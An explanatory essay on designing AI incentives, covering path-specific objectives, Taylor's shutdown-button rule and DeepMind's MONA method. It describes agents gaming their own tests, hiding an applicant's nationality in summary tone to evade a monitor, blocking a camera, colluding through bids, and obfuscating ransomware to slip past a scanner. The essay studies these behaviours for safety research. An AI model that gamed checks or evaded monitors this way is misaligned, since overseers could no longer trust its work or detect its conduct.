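*Discovering Agents* (2022) shows that whether the design works depends on how the designer trains the model. If a company fits the model to its past click data, as is common, then a change in how people respond to recommendations would change the data, the model's predictions and finally the policy that the recommender learns. The recommender would then be adapting to the way its posts influence people, which the design was supposed to prevent. The diagram in *Agent Incentives* looks the same whether or not the model is trained this way, so a designer can't rely on it to rule out a forbidden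 path. *Discovering Agents* proposes adding a node for the mechanism behind each variable, which makes the extra route visible.

In the two-article recommender, for example, the logs contain calm readers of the balanced article and agitated readers of the inflaming one. A model trained on these logs predicts 0.5 clicks for the balanced article and 0.7 for the inflaming one, so the recommender still chooses the inflaming article. Showing each article by itself wouldn't help, because the inflaming article agitates a reader before she decides whether to click. The designer needs data on how calm readers respond to the inflaming article, which ordinary logs don't include.

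### The agent's own behaviour as the baseline

As mentioned earlier, Taylor's 2016 rule has no outside default. To state it exactly, let *B* be the channel that the agent should ignore, such as a shutdown button, and *C* the outcome. If *d* and *d′* are probability distributions over the agent's actions, the score of *d′* against *d* is

v_d(*d′*) = E[U(*C*)],

where *B* responds to an action *A* drawn from *d*, and *C* responds to that *B* and to a separate action *A′* drawn from *d′*. The agent may use *d* only if no *d′* scores higher against it than *d* itself. Such a distribution always exists, for the same mathematical reason that games have Nash equilibria, though it may be hard to compute.

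An example from the discussion of the proposal shows how far the score can be from the AI's true utility. The AI outputs 0 or 1 and earns 1 point only if its output differs from an opponent's. The opponent sees the AI's output and copies it, so the AI always earns 0. Under the rule, an AI that always output 1 would treat the opponent's output as fixed at 1 and prefer to output 0. The same reasoning rules out favouring either number, so the only solution is to choose each with probability one half. The AI then scores 0.5 under the rule, while its true utility is still 0.

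A path-specific objective with a fixed default of 0 would do no better. It would count the opponent's output as 0, so the agent would output 1 and score a full point, and the opponent would copy it. No policy could earn anything in this game, so neither rule reduces the agent's real utility. But designers shouldn't treat either score as a forecast of what the agent will achieve.

A more serious objection is that Taylor's rule makes an AI ignore evidence about the button as well as its own influence over it. Suppose an AI sees a fair coin land and then makes either a paperclip or a staple. Someone presses a button if the coin shows heads, whatever the AI makes. A paperclip is worth 3 points if the button is pressed, a staple is worth 2 if it isn't, and anything else is worth nothing. A sensible AI would make paperclips on heads and staples on tails, for an average of 2.5 points. Under Taylor's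 rule, the AI instead evaluates its options using a separate draw of the button's state, independent of the coin it saw. It therefore always makes paperclips and averages 1.5 points.

One reply was that the rule works as intended, because the coin matters only through its effect on the button, and the designers wanted the AI to ignore effects through the button. The critic answered that designers also want an AI that notices signs of an imminent shutdown to be able to wind up its work safely, without trying to influence its operators' decision, and that Taylor's rule doesn't allow this.

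If the designer uses a policy baseline and takes the coin into account, then after heads the simulator predicts that someone will press the button under the default policy. The agent makes paperclips on heads and staples on tails, and still gains nothing by interfering with the button. With a fixed-state baseline, the button counts as unpressed because nobody has pressed it yet, so the agent always makes staples and averages only 1 point. A fixed-state baseline is therefore a poor choice when the delicate state is about to change for reasons unrelated to the agent.

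### Why experiments cannot settle the score

In the simplest case, a designer can calculate the objective from experiments. The expected clicks for the inflaming article, with readers in the mood that the balanced article produces, equal

Σ E[clicks | do(inflaming, mood = *m*)] × P(mood = *m* | do(balanced)),

summed over moods *m*. One experiment measures the moods that follow the balanced article. Another shows people the inflaming article while setting their mood by other means. For the two-article recommender, this gives the 0.4 found earlier.

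This calculation assumes that each variable has its own independent background term. That assumption could fail if, for example, irritable people were both easier to agitate and quicker to click. Such assumptions matter in practice. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) finds that two earlier studies of path-specific fairness used a dataset that violates a condition needed to guarantee their estimates.

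With several steps, independent background terms are usually not enough. Avin and colleagues prove exactly when experiments fail. The path-specific effect of X on Y is impossible to calculate, even from every possible experiment, if there is a variable W with

- a permitted path from X to W,
- a permitted path from W to Y, and
- a forbidden path from W to Y.

They call W a "recanting witness" because it has to behave as if X had changed along one route but not along another. If there is no such variable and the background terms are independent, experiments are enough to estimate the effect. Farquhar and colleagues restate this criterion with a misplaced negative, which reverses its meaning. In the AZT example, the witness is pneumonia, which affects survival both directly and through antibiotics, so researchers can't isolate AZT's effect with antibiotics held at their untreated level. They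 can isolate its effect with painkillers held at their untreated level, because headaches affect survival only through the painkillers.

Most agents that act more than once have a recanting witness. In the newsletter example, it is a reader's subscription to an angry columnist, which today's article can prompt. The subscription brings clicks directly, which is a permitted route to reward, but it also brings them by agitating her, which is a forbidden one. To score the article, the designer needs to know how much she would click if she subscribed but her mood stayed as it would have been without the subscription. That depends on whether this particular reader would have subscribed after today's article and whether she would have after the baseline article, and an experiment can show her only one of them.

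A small invented model shows that experiments can fail completely. The agent chooses A, which is 0 by default. S is either 0 or 1, Z copies S, and the utility U is 1 if S equals Z and 0 otherwise. Only the route through Z is forbidden. In one version, a fair coin toss sets S and A has no effect on it. In the other, choosing A = 1 turns the coin over after it lands.

| Version | Coin lands | S if A = 0 | S if A = 1 | Z filled in | Path-specific score of A = 1 |
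|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A has no effect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A has no effect | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A turns the coin over | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A turns the coin over | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In both versions, S is 1 half the time whatever the agent does, since turning over a fair coin leaves it fair. Z always copies S, and experiments that set S or Z directly also give identical results. No experiment of any size can therefore distinguish the two versions, but the objective for A = 1 is 1 in one version and 0 in the other.

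Avin and colleagues use a similar pair of models in their proof. In both, an outcome occurs two thirds of the time without a treatment and one third of the time with it. In one model the treatment changes the outcome in every case, and in the other it does so in a third of cases.

### What simulators, assumptions and bounds can supply

A simulator solves the problem by supplying the missing equations. The engineer can run it once with the agent's action and once with the default, using the same random numbers, to obtain both values of S for the same simulated reader. But whoever wrote the simulator decided how each reader would respond to both actions. In the coin example, two programmers could write simulators that both match all the experimental data but train opposite behaviour, so no amount of testing against experiments would reveal which one was right.

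Another option is to assume something about how the two values of S are related. Avin and colleagues note that a recanting witness causes no problem in linear models, where a given change in one variable always changes the next by the same amount. That is why the effect of 7 units in the earlier example with Z = 2X could be divided among its routes, although Pearl points out that experiments cannot identify the effect of that path in general. Farquhar and colleagues mention assuming that the values under different actions are independent. For the coin, S under A = 1 would then match S under A = 0 half the time. This gives an exact score of 0.5, but that score is wrong in both versions of the example.

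A designer who doesn't want to make such assumptions can calculate bounds on the action's score. Suppose S is 1 in 90% of cases under the agent's action and in 80% under the default. The two values must then agree in at least 70% of cases and at most 90%, so the score lies between 0.7 and 0.9. If every other action scores below 0.7, the designer knows which action is best without knowing its exact score. For the fair coin, the same calculation gives an uninformative range of 0 to 1. Bounds are most useful when the problematic variable nearly always takes the same value whatever the agent does.

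Statisticians have also proposed replacing the nested counterfactual with quantities that are easier to estimate. *Path-specific Effects Based on Information Accounts of Causality* (2021) defines an effect along a path that can be calculated even when there is a recanting witness. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) avoids nested counterfactuals and replaces them with questions that a future randomised trial could answer. For example, a recommender team might have an editor rewrite the inflammatory article in a calmer tone and measure how many people click on it. The two approaches are closely linked when there is no recanting witness, but not when there is one, which is when designers most need a substitute.

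*Types of path-specific causal mediation effects* lists other substitutes, including "randomized interventional" effects. The calculation then uses the mood of a reader drawn at random from those who received the default, instead of the mood this particular reader would have had under it. In the coin example, Z becomes a separate fair coin and matches S half the time, so the score is 0.5 in both versions. Experiments can establish this number because it doesn't depend on what S would have been for the same reader under both actions. But it describes a group, and a reader who arrived furious might be assigned a calm reader's mood unless the draw comes only from people who arrived in a similar state.

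An agent's designer can accept such a substitute more readily than a doctor who wants to know how a drug works. Farquhar and colleagues point out that all their approximations, even inaccurate ones, remove the incentive to control the delicate state as long as the filled-in value doesn't depend on the action. A random draw meets this condition, and so does a badly outdated record. But an inaccurate value can still make the agent's other choices worse. A recommender trained on the assumption that its readers are calm gains nothing by agitating them, but it may choose unsuitable articles when terrible news has upset them.

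## Training language models one step at a time

A designer who can't estimate how readers would have felt after a different article can use a blunter method and score each action without counting later rewards. Sebastian Farquhar, the first author of the 2022 proposal for path-specific objectives, and six colleagues at Google DeepMind developed this idea in *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), released in January 2025. The agent receives a reward for the immediate result of each action, plus a score from an overseer who judges how useful the action looks for the rest of the task.

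The method targets "multi-step" reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning a high reward through behaviour the designers would not want, and the researchers call a hack multi-step if at least two of its steps were needed together and neither was enough by itself. For example, an agent might block a security camera and then do what the camera was there to catch. The researchers think such plans are harder to detect than a single bad action, partly because an early step can undermine the evaluation of later ones.

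### The training signal

Let s_i be the state in which the agent chooses its action a_i. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action that maximises

r(s_i, a_i) + E[Σ γ^(j−i) r(s_j, a_j)],

where the sum covers every later step *j*, and γ is a discount that can make distant rewards count for less. MONA replaces the sum with the overseer's approval, so the agent maximises

r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i),

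where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the approval. In an existing training system, engineers can do this by cutting each recorded episode into one-step episodes and adding the approval to each reward.

An invented two-day version of the recommender shows how this differs from a path-specific objective. Suppose agitation takes a day to affect clicks. A reader who saw the inflaming article on Monday clicks on Tuesday's balanced article with probability 0.8 instead of 0.5. The recommender can also run a serial. The first part gets only 0.3 clicks on Monday, but the second gets 0.8 on Tuesday because readers want to know what happens next. An editor foresees this and gives the serial 0.3 points of approval and the other two articles none.

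| Monday's article | Monday's clicks | Tuesday's clicks | Ordinary score | Path-specific score, mood forbidden | MONA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Inflaming | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Serial | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

Ordinary training picks the inflaming article, and the other two methods pick the serial. The path-specific objective counts Tuesday's clicks except those caused by agitation, so the designer has to know how a calm reader would have behaved on Tuesday. MONA ignores all of Tuesday's clicks and relies on the editor's approval to credit the good ones, so nobody has to simulate a reader or decide in advance that mood is a delicate state. But if the editor overlooked the serial's appeal, MONA would pick the balanced article. And if she based her approval on a forecast of Tuesday's clicks regardless of their cause, she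 would give the inflaming article 0.3 and it would win with 0.7.

### Why the agent has no reason to prepare later cheats

*MONA* includes a theorem about the agent's incentives when it chooses a_i. An ordinary agent has a control incentive on every state and reward from step *i* to the end of the episode. A MONA agent has a control incentive on s_i and the two rewards at step *i*, but not on any later state or reward. The theorem's diagram uses s_i for the state that the action immediately produces, whereas the formulas above use it for the state in which the agent chooses.

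The proof applies the path criterion to the two diagrams. For an ordinary agent, the reward r_j at every step from *i* onward is a utility, and the path

a_i → s_i → s_(i+1) → … → s_j → r_j

leads to it. Every later state and reward is therefore on a path from the decision to a utility. For a MONA agent choosing a_i, the only utilities are r_i^I and r_i^A. The paths a_i → s_i → r_i^I and a_i → s_i → r_i^A allow incentives on s_i and on both rewards. But no arrow leads from a later state back to either reward, so no path from the decision to a utility can pass through a later state.

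The paths show only that these incentives are possible. To rule out incentives on later states, the overseer must give approval without looking at what happens later. If the overseer waits to see how things turn out, the diagram gains an arrow from a later state to r_i^A, and the agent may again have a reason to control that state. Even without this arrow, the agent may have a reason to influence the approval itself, for example by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well.

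### Writing tests for its own code

The researchers tested the method on two tasks with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model from 2024. Each task had two steps, and both training methods used the same rewards. The methods differed only in whether the reward for the second step also counted towards the first.

In the coding task, the agent reads a problem and writes ten tests for a solution. A frozen copy of the model rates whether each test is valid and correct, but not whether the tests cover the whole problem. The agent then writes the program, and its reward depends mainly on how many of its own tests the program passes. The task models a future in which people rely on an AI system to help measure its own work. Gemini already coded well, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement during training.

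After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was using the multi-step cheat, which is to write correct but trivial tests and then a program that does little more than pass them. For a problem about sorting a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and a program that returned its input unchanged, while the MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list.

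Over ten runs of each method, the ordinary agents earned more of the measured reward but did worse on held-out tests. The MONA agents also tried writing trivial tests during training but didn't learn to prefer them, because making the second step easier added nothing to the reward for the first.

### Hiding an applicant's nationality

In the other task, the agent summarises a loan application and then accepts or rejects it using only the summary. It is supposed to ignore the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalises summaries that mention or hint at it. The researchers generated synthetic data in which nationality always predicts the rewarded decision, while income and expenses predict it 70% of the time. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The agent can cheat by hiding the nationality in the summary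 and using it to decide.

| Result over five runs | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for loan decisions | Nearly perfect | About 0.4 |
| Monitor's penalty, out of 1 | Below 0.002 | Below 0.002 |
| Effect of changing only the stated nationality | Performance falls sharply | Almost none |

The ordinary agent hid the nationality in the tone of its summaries. One summary praised a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 for her "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, the summary warned that she had very little disposable income and that someone should verify her employment history. The monitor, which looked for references to nationality, found none.

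The agent hid what it was doing even in one run where the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward. The penalty may therefore not have taught the agent to hide this. The researchers suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began. If so, removing the monitor from training would not have kept the agent's reasoning visible.

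The researchers also tested whether the cheat needed both steps by giving the agent's summaries to an untrained copy of the model. Early in ordinary training, the agent had only a small advantage over the copy, so its summaries were swaying whichever model read them. The advantage grew later as the agent got better at reading its own hints. MONA prevented both forms of the cheat because it did not reward the summary for the decision that followed.

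### Blocking the camera

The third experiment uses a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent gets 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 points per step. The designers want one box in the hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The multi-step cheat is to push a box in front of the camera and then push both boxes into the hole.

The researchers first computed policies exactly, without a neural network. An agent that looked one step ahead and relied on approval for the rest pushed in one box, while agents that looked further ahead learned to block the camera. The researchers then trained neural networks with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, and found the same difference. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) takes the final rates from the researchers' released data. Ordinary agents cheated 91.5% of the time and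 behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. MONA agents cheated 0.0% of the time and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

This is better evidence about the horizon than about oversight, because the approval came from a policy that the researchers had already computed to behave correctly, which few real overseers would have. But the small world let the researchers test whether MONA works only by keeping agents from discovering the cheat. They started training from a policy that always blocked the camera, and MONA removed this behaviour.

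In a fourth experiment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried ways to collude, such as signalling through an opening bid of 0.0001 or 0.01, but went back to competing. The experiment was inconclusive because ordinary training produced no lasting collusion for MONA to prevent.

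Rewarding each step separately would not have been enough in the experiments that worked, since the ordinary agents in the language-model tasks also received a reward at each step. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) reports a similar result for a different technique. Çağatan and Zhao trained small Qwen2.5 models in a grid world where a shortcut brings a penalty only if a supervisor is present. The models learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was away. Using an algorithm that assigned credit to individual steps, by comparing different actions from the same position, made no difference. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to the models never trying the safe route, which left no success to credit. They did not test MONA, which would face the same difficulty if an agent never tried the actions its overseer would approve of.

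### How approval comes to depend on outcomes

Approval can come from many sources, and *MONA* ranks six of them from safest to least safe:

| Where the approval comes from | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves after this action | The agent is limited to plans the overseer could carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be to the agent | The overseer undervalues good plans they don't understand |
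| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, makes the forecast | Traders may foresee that a cheat will pay without pointing out that it is a cheat |
| The overseer finishes the task in a simulator and uses the result | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a cheat |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator and uses the result | The agent can learn any cheat that works in the simulator |
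| The agent finishes the task in the real world and uses the result | The method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning |

The researchers expect the second source to be right in many cases, and they used it in their main experiments. They also tested an approach close to the fourth. In the loan task, a frozen model read each summary and made a decision, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. The agent still optimised only one step at a time, and its own next choice had no effect on the score, somewhat as in decoupled approval. But it learned to encode the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary, because the frozen model responded to tone. So optimising one step at a time didn't prevent the cheat once approval depended on what happened next.

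Heath set out to explore this range in the camera world. He repackaged the released code, reran the exact version, and compared the published neural-network results without repeating the full training. He then replaced the perfect approval with approval learned from examples. One simple classifier estimated the probability that an action belonged to intended behaviour, another estimated the probability that it belonged to cheating, and the reward was the difference between the two probabilities.

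The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, while the original runs lasted about a million. He ran most settings only once. An agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat, so, as Heath points out, the lack of cheating may reflect poor training more than good oversight. Longer training could produce a competent agent or bring the cheating back.

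The classifiers also learned from examples labelled as cheating. This makes the test easier in one respect, because MONA is meant for cases where the overseer can't recognise cheating. Heath left approval based on simulated outcomes for future work, so the frozen-model experiment remains the main evidence that the guarantee weakens as approval gets closer to that kind.

### The cost of a short horizon

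In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. A MONA agent would have struggled to learn that move, because an overseer would have had to see its value in advance. In Go this would only be a disadvantage, since everyone agrees on what counts as winning. When a task's reward is only roughly right, a plan that nobody understands might be brilliant or might exploit a mistake in the reward, and the overseer may be unable to tell which.

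The researchers prove that the loss need not be large. Suppose the approval for an action equals the reward an expert would earn from the resulting state. The agent then picks the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards, and it earns at least as much as the expert would. If the expert's policy is optimal, so is the agent's. But both results measure success by the reward as written. If the expert would unknowingly complete a cheat that the agent had set up, the approval would include the reward from that cheat.

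How much foresight the overseer needs depends on the task. When the researchers added large random errors to the approval in the camera world, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Agents with very noisy approval also cheated more than agents with no approval, so a designer with a poor overseer may do better without it.

The overseer of a language model that operates a computer might approve a click on a restaurant's "Menu" link when the agent should have clicked "Book". In the online discussion of *MONA*, one of its researchers expected such mistakes to make the agent inefficient but not useless, because the overseer could approve going back at the next step. He also recommended showing the overseer the immediate result of each click. The theorem still applies in that case, because it allows approval to depend on the state the action directly produces.

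Designers can also compromise by counting the rewards from the next few steps and using approval only for later effects. In the camera world, a longer horizon generally improved performance and made cheating more common. But a longer horizon can also lower the reward. In a small example the researchers constructed, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. Even perfect training doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because an agent with a short horizon can reach the set-up for a longer cheat by accident and then exploit it.

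These drawbacks are most worth accepting when cheating would be dangerous and hard to detect. The researchers imagine an agent that earns money online and discovers that it can send ransomware. The developers penalize the agent in training when a scanner flags the malicious code. Under ordinary training, the agent might learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, compressing the code would bring no extra reward unless the overseer saw some reason to approve of it.

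They did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, when developers could still usually detect and correct cheating. They say the core team has since moved on to other work and would like others to try the method on more realistic tasks. Heath's extension stays in the grid world, so the evidence on language models still comes from two-step tasks with a 2024 model.

### Cheats that fit in one step

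MONA would not help with the original two-article recommender, because the inflaming article agitates a reader and gets the extra click within the same step, so it still scores 0.7 against 0.5. The coding agent could also cheat in one step. In some runs it wrote a program with a long chain of "if" statements that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. This didn't increase its reward in the final version of the task, but only because the researchers had added a penalty for long programs.

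Training a chatbot on ratings of single replies is already close to one-step training with approval, and it still allows a lot of this kind of cheating. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained a model on one reply at a time, using another model to predict which replies people would prefer. The predicted preference kept rising, but performance on a separate evaluation improved at first and then declined. The model had learned habits that the predictor overrated, such as asking several questions at once. Training on whole conversations produced some of the same habits, so changing the horizon would have done little to prevent them.

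*MONA* argues that designers should make each step small enough for an overseer to judge accurately, and too small to do unacceptable harm. Smaller steps are easier to check, but they leave more of the task beyond the horizon, so the overseer has to foresee more of it. For a very capable agent, the safe size might be too small to be practical.

A designer could also use a path-specific objective within each step. For the two-article recommender, this would lower the inflaming article's score to 0.4. This score is easier to estimate for one step than over several days, because any subscription prompted by today's article can't bring in clicks until after the step has ended.

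## Testing for harm that remains after the incentive is gone

A path-specific recommender can still agitate its readers. In the earlier variant where the inflaming article gets 0.6 clicks on its merits and the balanced one gets 0.5, the recommender shows everyone the inflaming article, even though it is not rewarded for agitating them.

### Impact incentives

Carey gives a formal definition of the impact incentive, which covers such cases. The modeller picks a baseline policy π′, a way of measuring distance δ, and a threshold *c*. There is an impact incentive on a variable X if, for every optimal policy π,

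E[δ(X under π, X under π′)] > *c*

for some setting of the background terms. In the recommender, let the distance be 1 if a reader's mood differs between the two policies and 0 if it doesn't, and let the baseline policy show the balanced article. With the inflaming article at 0.6, the distance is 1 for every reader who would otherwise have stayed calm, so there is an impact incentive on mood for any threshold below 1.

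An agent can have either kind of incentive without the other:

| Direct clicks, inflaming article | Clicks added by agitation | Objective | Article chosen | Instrumental control incentive on mood | Impact incentive on mood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.3 | All clicks | Inflaming | Yes | Yes |
| 0.4 | 0.05 | All clicks | Balanced | Yes | No |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | Path-specific | Balanced | No | No |
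| 0.6 | 0.3 | Path-specific | Inflaming | No | Yes |

The last column depends on the baseline. If the company compared the new recommender with an old one that already showed everybody the inflaming article, it would find no impact in any row where the new one does the same.

A diagram allows an impact incentive on X if and only if directed paths lead from the decision to X and from the decision to some utility. X doesn't have to lead to the utility. If no path leads from the decision to X, then X has the same value under every policy and the distance is zero. If no path leads from the decision to any utility, every policy is optimal, so the baseline is an optimal policy with no impact. When both paths exist, Carey constructs a model in which X and the utility each copy a decision of 0 or 1. The only optimal choice is 1, which gives X a different value than a baseline policy that chooses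 0.

The criterion is much harder to satisfy by redesigning the objective. A designer can stop counting clicks that come through mood, but the article still affects mood and still earns clicks. The diagram can't rule out an impact incentive for anything the agent can affect unless the agent's decision has no effect on its reward. So the designer has to find out how large the impact is.

One response to the remaining harm is to penalise it. A penalty of more than 0.1 for agitating a reader would make the recommender choose the balanced article again. Carey points out that such a penalty minimises the impact for a given level of reward, but also brings back an incentive to control the protected variable. He recommends using a penalty when designers know how the variable ought to behave. For example, they may want a recommender to counter political content creators who are pushing users toward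 extremism.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility preservation, a penalty that doesn't require anyone to name the protected variable. The penalty discourages actions that greatly change how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals, on the theory that such actions probably also affect what people care about. The 2026 method adjusts the penalty's strength while the agent is running and guarantees a limit on how often violations occur.

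Impact is hard to measure because nobody can observe the same reader under two policies. Carey suggests comparing the distribution of moods under each policy, which an experiment can measure. This is practical, but it can miss harm. For example, a recommender that made a thousand angry readers calm and a thousand calm readers angry would leave the distribution unchanged.

### A simulated recommender

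The main experiment on what remains after the incentive is gone uses a simulator from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), which studied recommenders that become more accurate by changing their users. The simulator has ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step it draws a user, favouring the types most loyal to the service, and the recommender, a small neural network, picks an article for the top position. The user's type then becomes more loyal, in proportion to its interest in that article, and slightly more interested in articles of that kind.

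Krueger and colleagues trained the recommenders with two methods at once. Ordinary gradient descent taught each one to predict the current click. Every ten steps, population-based training replaced the worst fifth of 20 recommenders with copies of the best fifth. Only the copying depended on how today's article affected tomorrow's users, because a recommender whose earlier choices had made its users predictable got better scores and was more likely to be copied.

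Over 20 trials, the copying made recommenders accurate sooner. It also made users' interests change faster and further, and the user base typically shrank to a single type within a few hundred steps. More accurate recommenders might change users more anyway, so Krueger and colleagues also compared the drift in users' interests at equal levels of accuracy. The copying increased this drift when accuracy was above 60% but reduced it when accuracy was low.

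Farquhar and colleagues then applied a path-specific objective to the score that determines which recommenders get copied. They ran 20 copies of the environment for 2,000 steps, with ten recommendations at each step, and repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds. Users' interests were the delicate state. To score a recommender, they replaced those interests with values from each of the three baselines described earlier. They measured drift by the cosine distance between a user type's original and current interests, which is zero when the relative strengths of the interests haven't changed.

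All three baselines slowed the drift in users' interests with little extra training time or loss of accuracy, and the policy baseline did marginally better than the other two. Interests still drifted, as they did even when the recommendations were random. Loyalty, which the researchers hadn't treated as delicate, changed as fast as before.

This follows from the simulator's rules. Suppose a type of user has an interest of 0.8 in football and 0.6 in cooking, and clicks on each topic with that probability. Each time the recommender shows a topic, the simulator adds 0.003 to the user's interest in it, then rescales both interests so that their squares still sum to 1. A good recommender shows football every time.

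| Recommender | Football after 200 articles | Cooking after 200 articles | Cosine distance from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always shows football | 0.94 | 0.35 | 0.039 |
| Shows each topic half the time | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.001 |

If the score keeps interests fixed at their initial values, football always counts as 0.8, and the recommender gets no credit for raising it to 0.94. But 0.8 is still more than 0.6, so the recommender shows football anyway and the user's interest in cooking fades. The objective removed the drift that came from favouring recommenders with more predictable users, but it couldn't remove the drift that comes from giving people what they already like.

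The simulator makes users more interested in whatever they see, so these results are weak evidence of how large either part is among real readers. They do show that an unstable delicate state can change a good deal even when the agent has no incentive to change it.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues had tried a different remedy, called context swapping. They trained several learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and moved every learner to another copy at each step. If a recommender made its users more predictable, the next recommender to serve them would get the benefit.

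They first tested the idea on a game so simple that anyone could see whether a learner was exploiting its influence on the future. The learner repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gains half a point now and loses a full point in the next round. The researchers set the learners to maximise only the current reward, so a learner passes if it defects. Learners trained by an ordinary policy-gradient method almost always passed. With population-based training added and a large population, many learners cooperated, because this method copies high-scoring learners, and those tended to be the ones whose earlier cooperation had raised their rewards. Context swapping brought cooperation back down to nearly its original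 level in most settings, but it stayed as high as 20% in one with ten learners and copying after every step.

The same could happen with one-step training such as MONA if a team then kept the agents whose results were best over a longer period.

Context swapping didn't work in the recommender simulator. Krueger and colleagues found that it had no significant effect on drift when they combined it with population-based training. In Farquhar and colleagues' longer comparison, it looked effective at first because constantly changing environments slowed down learning, and a recommender that hasn't learned much doesn't show the same topic over and over. Later, the variety of users made the recommenders more accurate, which increased drift, so a shorter experiment would have been misleading.

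Swapping also leaves some of the incentive in place, because each learner eventually returns to a copy it has already influenced. The copies also diverge because each has its own history of recommendations, so the best article for the users in one may be a poor choice in another. A path-specific objective avoids this divergence by starting each comparison from the users the recommender actually has.

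### Correlated variables

In one experiment, Krueger and colleagues trained learners with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action by averaging the rewards that followed it, and set them to ignore future rewards. Starting from conditions chosen to make failure possible, 10 of 30 learners came to cooperate most of the time, as if they were investing in their own future. Each learner tended to repeat its last move, so most of its cooperative moves followed cooperation and earned 0, while most of its defections followed defection and earned −0.5. This correlation, rather than selection over long periods, made cooperating look no worse than defecting on average.

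In 2021, Armstrong and Gorman raised a similar objection to path-specific objectives. They criticised the proposal by Carey and colleagues to reward a recommender for the clicks it would get if users still had their original opinions. In their example, a mobile game chooses a new player's first opponent to maximise the player's spending. A beginner who loses to an opponent with an expensive weapon may conclude that the weapon was responsible and buy it. To remove the incentive to mislead beginners, the designer predicts each player's purchases from that player's original ranking of the weapons.

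This works if the choice is between a longsword and a flashy sword that costs more but is no better. Players start out knowing the two are equally good. With that ranking restored, they would buy the cheaper longsword whichever opponent they met, so the system gains nothing by choosing the opponent with the flashy sword.

Now replace the flashy sword with a flashy mace. A beginner who loses to a mace overrates maces but also learns something about how to use one. The designer restores the original ranking and leaves this knowledge alone. To score the match, the system has to predict what a player with knowledge of maces and an accurate ranking would buy, and no such player appears in its data. At least two rules fit all the players it has seen:

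| Player | In the data? | Purchase, if ranking decides | Purchase, if knowledge decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw a longsword, ranks the weapons equally | Yes | Longsword | Longsword |
| Saw a mace, overrates maces | Yes | Mace | Mace |
| Saw a mace, ranks the weapons equally | No | Longsword | Mace |

If the system has learned the rule based on knowledge, it goes on matching beginners with the mace even after the ranking is restored. More data might not help much, because the few real players who see a mace and still rank the weapons equally may be unusual, such as an artist who ignores how well weapons work and buys the mace for its looks. The system would then choose everyone's opponent based on what artists do.

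Everitt agreed that a variable without a control incentive isn't safe from influence, since the agent may still affect it as a side effect, especially when the variable is correlated with utility. The concept was meant to capture only an agent's instrumental goals, so he and his colleagues had added the word "instrumental" to its name in *Agent Incentives*. The response was that the problem is more dangerous than side effects. When two variables share information, an agent can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the protected one, so the method doesn't do what its designers intended. Everitt accepted that there might be subtleties.

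Both sides are partly right, because the example contains two different problems. If ranking decides what players buy, the correct path-specific score would favour neither match, so the system has estimated the score badly, and better experiments could fix this. But if knowing how to use a mace makes players buy one, the correct score favours the mace. The system then misleads beginners about the mace's value as a side effect, and better estimation won't stop it.

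The estimation problem can arise even when a team experiments carefully. Suppose agitated readers always scroll fast, and the team's click predictor uses both mood and scrolling speed. Because the two always occur together, the data can't show which matters, and some common methods would give each half of the credit, or 0.15 clicks. The team replaces the reader's mood with calm but leaves the measured scrolling speed unchanged. The original inflaming article, worth 0.4 on its merits, now scores 0.55 and beats the balanced article. The team should have replaced both values, because under the exact definition of a path-specific objective, a reader whose mood has its default value also scrolls at the default speed.

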